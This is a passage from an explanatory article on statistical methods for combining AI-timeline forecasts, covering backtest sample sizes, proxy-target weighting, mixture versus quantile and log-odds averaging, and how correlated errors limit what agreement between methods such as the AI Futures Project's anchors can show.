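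Frazier and colleagues recommend estimating the models and the weights in one step. They tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, using a score on which higher is better. Equal weights scored 3.3481, separately estimated weights 3.3459 and the one-step method 3.3596. They found no evidence that separately estimated weights beat equal ones (p = 0.83), but strong evidence that the one-step method did (p < 0.001). However, their proof that one-step estimation does better applies as the record grows without limit. With a handful of AI forecasts, estimating everything together brings back the problem that Huang and Lee identified in large regressions.

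The number of forecasts needed can be estimated for a simple case. Suppose one combination has the optimal weights and another has an MSE higher by a fraction x. If the errors are unbiased, normally distributed and independent from one forecast to the next, and the weights are fixed, the number of forecasts that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is about

n = 7.85 × (4/x + 2)

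| Extra MSE of the worse combination | Independent forecasts needed | Years, at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 330 | 82 |
| 25% | 141 | 35 |
| 50% | 78 | 20 |
| 100% | 47 | 12 |

Comparing two separate indicators usually takes even more forecasts, because their errors are less correlated. Detecting a 10% difference in MSE takes about 670 forecasts if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, and about 2,600 if the correlation is 0.5.

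Adding benchmarks doesn't solve this, because a new technique raises many scores at once. If the differences in squared error between two forecasting methods have a correlation of 0.5 across benchmarks, a hundred benchmarks in one year provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Backtests are better at exposing serious faults than at deciding between two reasonable sets of weights. In Pimpale and colleagues' test, the route from compute through Elo had 5.8 times the squared error of the best route. About 22 independent forecasts are enough to establish a gap that large if the two routes' errors have a correlation of 0.5. A forecaster can therefore use a backtest to drop a route like that, or to find that a trend's forecasts are always too low.

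### Learning weights from substitute targets

Since AGI hasn't arrived, a forecaster who wants to learn weights from past errors has to use a proxy, such as next year's ECI, and assume that the same weights work for forecasting AGI.

Weights learned on a proxy may not suit forecasts of AGI, because a forecast of AGI contains both the indicator's error on the proxy and an error in converting the proxy into progress towards AGI. If the conversion error is the same for every indicator, it acts like noise in the outcome and leaves the optimal weights unchanged. If it differs between indicators, the weights learned on the proxy can be badly wrong.

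In an invented example, a benchmark trend and a compute trend are each used to forecast next year's index. Their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.25, so the optimal weights are 0.75 on benchmarks and 0.25 on compute. Now suppose that benchmark gains translate poorly into progress on real work, because benchmarks over-represent tasks that are easy to check, and that this adds an independent error with a variance of 2.25 to the benchmark forecast. For the compute forecast, the added variance is only 0.25.

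| Weights on benchmarks and compute | MSE on the proxy | MSE on the real target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25, optimal for the proxy | 0.84 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 0.425 and 0.575, optimal for the real target | 1.11 | 1.60 |

The weights learned on the proxy are 31% worse than equal weights on the target that matters. A longer record of the proxy would estimate those weights more precisely but would not show that they do worse on the target. Compute could instead be the indicator that converts badly, in which case the proxy weights would favour benchmarks too little. Nobody has data on the conversion errors, so choosing between these cases requires judgement about what the indicators measure.

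Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast some targets well and others poorly. Their median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, were almost exactly right. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

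The benchmark results also did little to settle the disagreement about dates. According to Epoch AI, respondents who expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later (the second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant). Some people expect a late date because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly. Others expect scores to rise quickly but think that high scores mean less, so they may forecast the same scores for next year as someone who expects AGI soon. Scoring those forecasts can't show which of them is right about the date, because they disagree only about what the scores imply for AGI.

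The weights given to indicators also depend on which outcomes are easiest to score. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a check of a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, pointed out that the scenario's predictions about benchmarks and revenue can already be graded, but its claims about whether AI systems share human goals can't be graded until something goes wrong.

A forecaster can test part of the assumption by learning weights on one proxy and scoring them on another. For example, weights learned from errors in forecasting ECI could be applied to forecasts of revenue or of the length of real research tasks that AI completes. If the weights did worse than a simple average on the new proxy, there would be little reason to use them for AGI, which is still further from the data. Success would not prove that the weights suit AGI, since all the proxies might differ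 from it in the same way.

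## Turning several indicators into one distribution of arrival dates

A single combined date leaves out the chance that a milestone arrives much earlier or later, so forecasters of AI timelines usually publish probability distributions over dates. Combining several distributions requires choosing a rule, and the choice often affects the width of the combined distribution more than its centre.

### Three rules and one example

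Suppose three indicators each give a normal distribution for the arrival date of a milestone, centred on the start of 2028, 2029 and 2032 respectively. Each distribution has a standard deviation of 2 years and a weight of one-third.

A weighted mixture averages the probabilities at each date. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that forecast i gives to arrival by date t, then

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t)

The three forecasts give probabilities of 84%, 69% and 16% for arrival by the start of 2030, so the mixture gives 56%. Because the forecasts have equal widths, the variance of the mixture is the variance of any one forecast plus the variance of their centres. This is 4 + 2.89 = 6.89, so the standard deviation is 2.6 years.

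Quantile averaging instead takes the mean of the forecasts' dates at each probability: the mean of the three dates by which arrival has a 10% chance, the mean of the three medians, and so on. For a normal distribution with centre μ and standard deviation σ, each of these dates is μ + σz, where z depends only on the probability. The combined distribution's centre, 2029.7, is therefore the mean of the three centres, and its standard deviation, 2.0 years, is the mean of the three standard deviations, so disagreement between the forecasts doesn't widen it.

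The third rule converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), averages these at each date, and converts the result back to a probability.

| Rule | Standard deviation (years) | Arrival by start of 2028 | Arrival by start of 2030 | Arrival after start of 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mixture | 2.6 | 28% | 56% | 5.5% |
| Quantile averaging | 2.0 | 20% | 57% | 1.5% |
| Averaging of log-odds | 1.9 | 18% | 57% | 1.2% |

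(Normal distributions keep the arithmetic simple, but these put some probability on dates that have already passed. Real timeline forecasts usually have a longer tail towards late dates.)

The mixture suits models that rest on competing assumptions, at most one of which is right. Each weight is then the probability that a model's assumptions hold, and disagreement between the models is a real source of uncertainty. The mixture's advantage is clearest when the models are far apart. If one model gives 2028 and another 2040, each with a standard deviation of 1 year, the mixture keeps both peaks, while quantile averaging puts 95% of the probability between 2032 and 2036, where both models put almost none.

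Quantile averaging is better when the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same distribution, for example when three analysts fit the same trend to slightly different data. The differences between the forecasts are then mostly error, so they shouldn't widen the combined forecast. But the method fails if any forecast gives a substantial chance that the milestone never arrives, because some of the dates to be averaged are then infinite.

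Averaging log-odds suits forecasters who have each weighed all the evidence they know of, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who is nearly certain. In the example, if the third forecast's probability of arrival by 2028 fell from 2% to 0.01%, the mixture would fall only from 28% to 27%, but the log-odds average would fall from 18% to 3%. If that forecast gave a probability of zero, the log-odds average would also be zero.

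### When averages are too cautious

Under all three rules, the combined probability for any date lies between the lowest and highest individual probabilities. That is too cautious if the forecasters have different evidence. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, consider several forecasters who each give an event a 90% chance based on separate evidence. Together, their evidence should support a probability above 90%, but any average of their forecasts is still 90%. With three forecasters, a base rate of 50% and fully separate evidence, the odds of 9 to 1 multiply to 729 to 1, or 99.9%.

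They prove that a weighted average of different forecasts is always under-confident if each forecast is the best possible given the information behind it. Their remedy, extremizing, moves the average further from the base rate, even when that means moving it towards 50%. For example, if it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, extremizing raises the forecast.

AGI forecasters have no agreed base rate to move away from and may not have separate evidence. If three people read the same METR chart and each arrive at 90%, the combined probability should stay close to 90%. To extremize a timeline, a forecaster has to claim that the indicators are at least partly independent.

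### Weighting models by judgement

In a 2023 review, Epoch AI used two of these rules to combine forecasts of AGI or of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It separated five explicit models from five forecasts based on judgement, and asked eight staff members to weight each one by how much they trusted it. A model's weight represented the chance that its assumptions and method were essentially accurate. Epoch AI rescaled each person's weights to sum to one, averaged them across staff, and used the averages as the weights in a mixture.

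| Model | What the forecast rests on | Average weight | Arrival by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compute needed to match a brain or evolution | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Research so far without success | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Past changes in how economies produce | 0.16 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights | Pace of major discoveries | 0.03 | 8% | After 3000 |
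| Whole brain emulation | When simulating a human brain becomes feasible | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| Weighted mixture | – | – | 27% | 2089 |

The judgement-based forecasts came from surveys, a forecasting platform and individuals, and the forecasters may already have taken the models into account. Epoch AI therefore averaged the log-odds of these forecasts, which gave a 57% chance by 2050 and a median of 2045. The two combined medians are 44 years apart.

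The models' combined forecast also depends heavily on who sets the weights. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, while another gave them 0.14. Depending on whose weights we apply to the published probabilities, the chance of arrival by 2050 ranges from 16% to 41%.

Epoch AI warned that the choice of combination rule mattered even more than the weights. With the same weights, quantile averaging would give a median of at least 2102, compared with 2089 for the mixture. The quantile-averaged median could be far later, because it would rise by 30 years for every thousand years added to the insights model's median, despite that model's 3% weight. In the mixture, a model with a 3% weight can change any probability by at most three percentage points.

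The review's mixture has two limitations. Rescaling the weights to sum to one leaves no probability for all five models being wrong. The models also forecast somewhat different events. For example, the brain emulation model forecasts when emulation will become feasible, but AGI may not need emulation.

### Two methods with the same inputs

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the dates for the AI 2027 scenario. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, defined as an AI system that does any coding task in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, but 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run in large numbers.

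Their first method extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon. Lifland started from 15 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80% reliability in early 2025. His median estimate of the horizon required was 10 working years, or 20,000 hours. Reaching it takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at his median rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to 37 months, and a horizon of any length arrives within 45 months. Lifland gave this faster pattern a 45% probability. The simulations also allowed for AI speeding up AI research.

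The second method starts from the date when AI systems reach the ceiling of RE-Bench, the machine-learning research benchmark, and adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work. The gaps include handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for them add up to about 42 months. But 18 of those months are for handling longer tasks, and he based that estimate partly on the METR doubling times used in the first method.

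In May 2025 he revised both models after receiving criticism.

| Lifland's method | Median, April 2025 | Median, May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | August 2027 | February 2029 | 18 months later |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 | 15 months later |

The largest correction changed how both models treated diminishing returns in software research. It moved the first model's median 13 months later and the second's 8 months later. The two medians were 16 months apart before the revision and 13 months apart after it, so comparing them in April would not have revealed the error that made both too early.

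The choice of forecaster also mattered more than the choice of method. With the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Jurkovic's median was 2027, Lifland's was 2028, and the median from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch was 2032. Lifland's two methods gave medians much less than five years apart, as did Jurkovic's.

Lifland trusted the second method considerably more than the first. His overall forecast also allowed for influences outside the models, so it wasn't a weighted average of the two methods. Those influences made its April 2025 median, 2030, later than either method's.

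### Three anchors for one threshold

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a forecast in August 2026 that combines three methods. Its milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The three methods, which the group calls anchors, each estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. A single model projects the growth of effective compute.

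| Anchor | What the forecaster extends | What counts as arrival | Assumption most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up a leading company's engineers | A speed-up of about 20-fold in the simple version | Staff can judge their own speed-up |
| Time horizon | The length of coding task that AI completes | Unclear, and perhaps no finite length | How much easier each doubling is than the last |
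| Revenue | The leading developer's revenue at each level of capability | A guess at revenue when coding is automated | Revenue keeps rising exponentially with capability |

In the simple version of the uplift method, the speed-up minus one doubles at a constant rate. If the speed-up is u today, the threshold is U and the doubling time is d, then

time to arrival = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave medians of 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. These medians imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028.

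The group gives uplift the most weight because it finds the level that corresponds to an automated coder clearer for uplift than for revenue or the time horizon, and because it expects the uplift trend to stay closer to exponential as effective compute grows. In the formula, doubling the uplift threshold from 20 to 40 adds only 5 months, which supports the first reason. By contrast, Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon required in AI 2027 ran from 1 month to 1,200 years, which is nearly 14 doublings, or more than five years at his median rate.

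The second reason matters because the time-horizon version is so sensitive to a single parameter, which sets whether horizons grow faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. According to the note, even rough estimates of uplift should give much narrower intervals.

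But present uplift is hard to measure. An uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's lower bound from a METR study, would lengthen the wait from 21 months to 44, while an uplift of 4, reported in an Anthropic staff survey, would shorten it to 13. The threshold for uplift is fairly clear, so the main difficulty is estimating its current value. For the time horizon, the threshold is the larger problem.

The growth rate of uplift is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Claude Mythos Preview, about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of roughly two months. But the first figure is the median for 30 people chosen because they used the company's coding tool heavily, and the second is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-run trend in Anthropic's capability index.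 Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

For revenue, the group fitted an exponential curve in which the leading company's revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. Its earlier, cruder method, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), projected frontier companies' revenue to grow 4.1-fold a year from about $20 billion, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The new version can allow for a slowdown in building data centres, but it still can't separate capability from other causes of revenue growth, such as profit margins or the share of compute that serves customers.

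Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead each chose their own weights for a mixture of the anchors. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project post quotes the model's website as giving uplift a weight of 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast, which leaves about half for the other two anchors combined. The same comment gives a median of October 2027 for the uplift anchor, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. This median is earlier than the simple formula's date because, in the full model, the doubling time can shorten and AI can speed up research.

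All three anchors estimate the same unknown quantity, so the forecaster could reasonably treat them as noisy measurements and combine them inside the model instead of using a mixture. The mixture is more cautious because it keeps any disagreement about the threshold in the final distribution.

### What agreement between methods is worth

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and took this as some reason for more confidence. Sarma and colleagues similarly describe compute growth, benchmark saturation and time horizons as independent trend lines that raise confidence when they converge. Both arguments depend on how independent the methods' errors are.

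Under the equal-correlation formula, the average of m forecasts has an error variance of s²(c + (1 − c)/m). For n independent forecasts it is s²/n. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

n = m/(1 + (m − 1)c)

With three forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, n is 3/2.6, or 1.15. The table shows n at different correlations, along with the error of an average if each forecast's error has a standard deviation of 2 years.

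| Error correlation | Effective number, 3 forecasts | Standard deviation of their average's error (years) | Effective number, 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.15 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.82 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.86 | 1.22 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three forecasts reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 7%, and averaging any number of them gives at most the equivalent of 1.25 independent forecasts.

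Nobody has measured the correlation between the three anchors, but it is probably high because all three use the same projection of effective compute. If compute growth or algorithmic progress falls short of that projection, all three dates will be too early. The model also treats ECI as linear in the logarithm of effective compute, so the revenue curve relies on the same series, and the AI Futures Project used a capability index to adjust the growth of uplift. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that four-fifths of the error variance came from shared sources such as these and one-fifth from mistakes specific to each anchor.

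The same person also chose the parameters for every anchor. Kokotajlo says he guessed them before seeing the dates they implied, which is a useful precaution. But someone who expects an automated coder in 2028 may still choose a revenue threshold and a current uplift that both fit that date, even without calculating the result. The post acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

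Close agreement between methods doesn't show whether they are accurate or merely alike. If two forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 2 years each, they fall within a year of each other 28% of the time when the errors are independent and 57% of the time when the correlation is 0.8, although the forecasts are no more accurate in the second case. If the errors are normal, with known and equal variances and correlations, the gaps between forecasts are statistically independent of the error of their average. Agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy only when the size of the errors is uncertain, and even then a high correlation could explain it instead.

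The agreement rules out some mistakes. An absurd time-horizon threshold, for instance, would probably have given a date far from the other two. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident, and a 7% narrower distribution could fairly be described that way, but the word "independently" is harder to defend.

He also cited a fourth method, which compares actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at about 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. But this method also overlaps with the others, because he helped write the scenario and the comparison includes coding uplift.

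The trend lines in the RAND review have similar problems, because new training techniques and larger training runs affect several of them at once. Sarma and colleagues are more careful elsewhere in the review, where they note that all the forecasting methods share significant limitations. They suggest that examining the models of technological change behind the forecasts may be more useful to policymakers than averaging the forecasts as independent data points. They also warn that the companies investing most in AI often predict the earliest dates, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts.

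### What judgement weights leave uncorrected

Judgement weights have one clear advantage over weights estimated from a record of three or four errors. A lucky year for one indicator can't distort them, because the forecaster doesn't calculate them from the record. They therefore avoid sampling error, but they do nothing about bias in the forecasts. The bias of the combined mean date is

Σ wᵢbᵢ

where bᵢ is the bias of forecast i. If three methods give dates that are 1, 1.5 and 3 years too early on average, every set of positive weights gives a date between 1 and 3 years too early.

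The weights can also add bias, because people tend to trust models that support what they already believe. In Epoch AI's review, staff who gave more weight to Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast also tended to give more to biological anchors, the model she had built. Averaging the weights of eight colleagues reduces the effect of individual quirks but keeps any preference they share. Forecasters can limit the problem by committing to weights before they see the predicted dates, and by keeping the weights closer to equal where the reasons for preferring one method are weak.

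If the methods have similar medians, the weights mainly affect the tails. Suppose one method gives a 5% chance of arrival after 2040 and another gives 30%. Raising the first method's weight from one half to three-quarters reduces the combined chance from 17.5% to about 11%. The median may hardly change, but the difference is large for someone planning around late arrival.

No weighting of the listed methods covers the possibility that all of them are wrong. Halstead allowed for this by adjusting the results by hand. His version of the model gave an automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Adding a component to the mixture with a weight of 14%, no chance of arrival by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035 would have had roughly the same effect. Stating such a component openly would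 let readers judge whether 14% is a reasonable allowance for unknown faults.

Lifland made a similar adjustment in 2025. The model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, and he moved his own median to 2030. By August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate, although the milestone hasn't been reached yet, so neither date can be confirmed.

### Reporting the members beside the mixture

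A mixture with a standard deviation of 2.6 years could come from three forecasts that disagree or from three that agree but are each very uncertain. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the forecaster also publishes the individual forecasts. Epoch AI's review lists every forecast's probabilities, median and weight beside the combined result. *Timelines Forecast* gives each method's median and 80% interval for each forecaster.

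It also helps to show how the mixture changes when one forecast is left out. In the example at the start of this section, it changes as follows.

| Forecasts in the mixture | Centre | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2029.7 | 2.6 |
| Without the 2028 forecast | 2030.5 | 2.5 |
| Without the 2029 forecast | 2030.0 | 2.8 |
| Without the 2032 forecast | 2028.5 | 2.1 |

The forecast for 2032 matters most, so a reader who distrusts it knows to move the centre more than a year earlier.

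To test an assumption that all the forecasts share, the forecaster has to change it in every forecast at once, because leaving out one forecast at a time keeps the assumption in the others. If progress from October 2026 were a third slower than all three indicators imply, each remaining wait would be 50% longer. The centre of the mixture would then move from 2029.7 to 2031.1, a bigger change than leaving out any single forecast makes.

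The report should also state the conditions attached to the dates. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Before then the group had been unclear about this, with some of its forecasters explicitly assuming it and its supplementary material implying the opposite. A forecast that allows for government intervention or a voluntary pause estimates something different, so it doesn't belong in the same mixture.

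Earlier versions of a forecast are also worth publishing because they show how far new evidence can move it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount.
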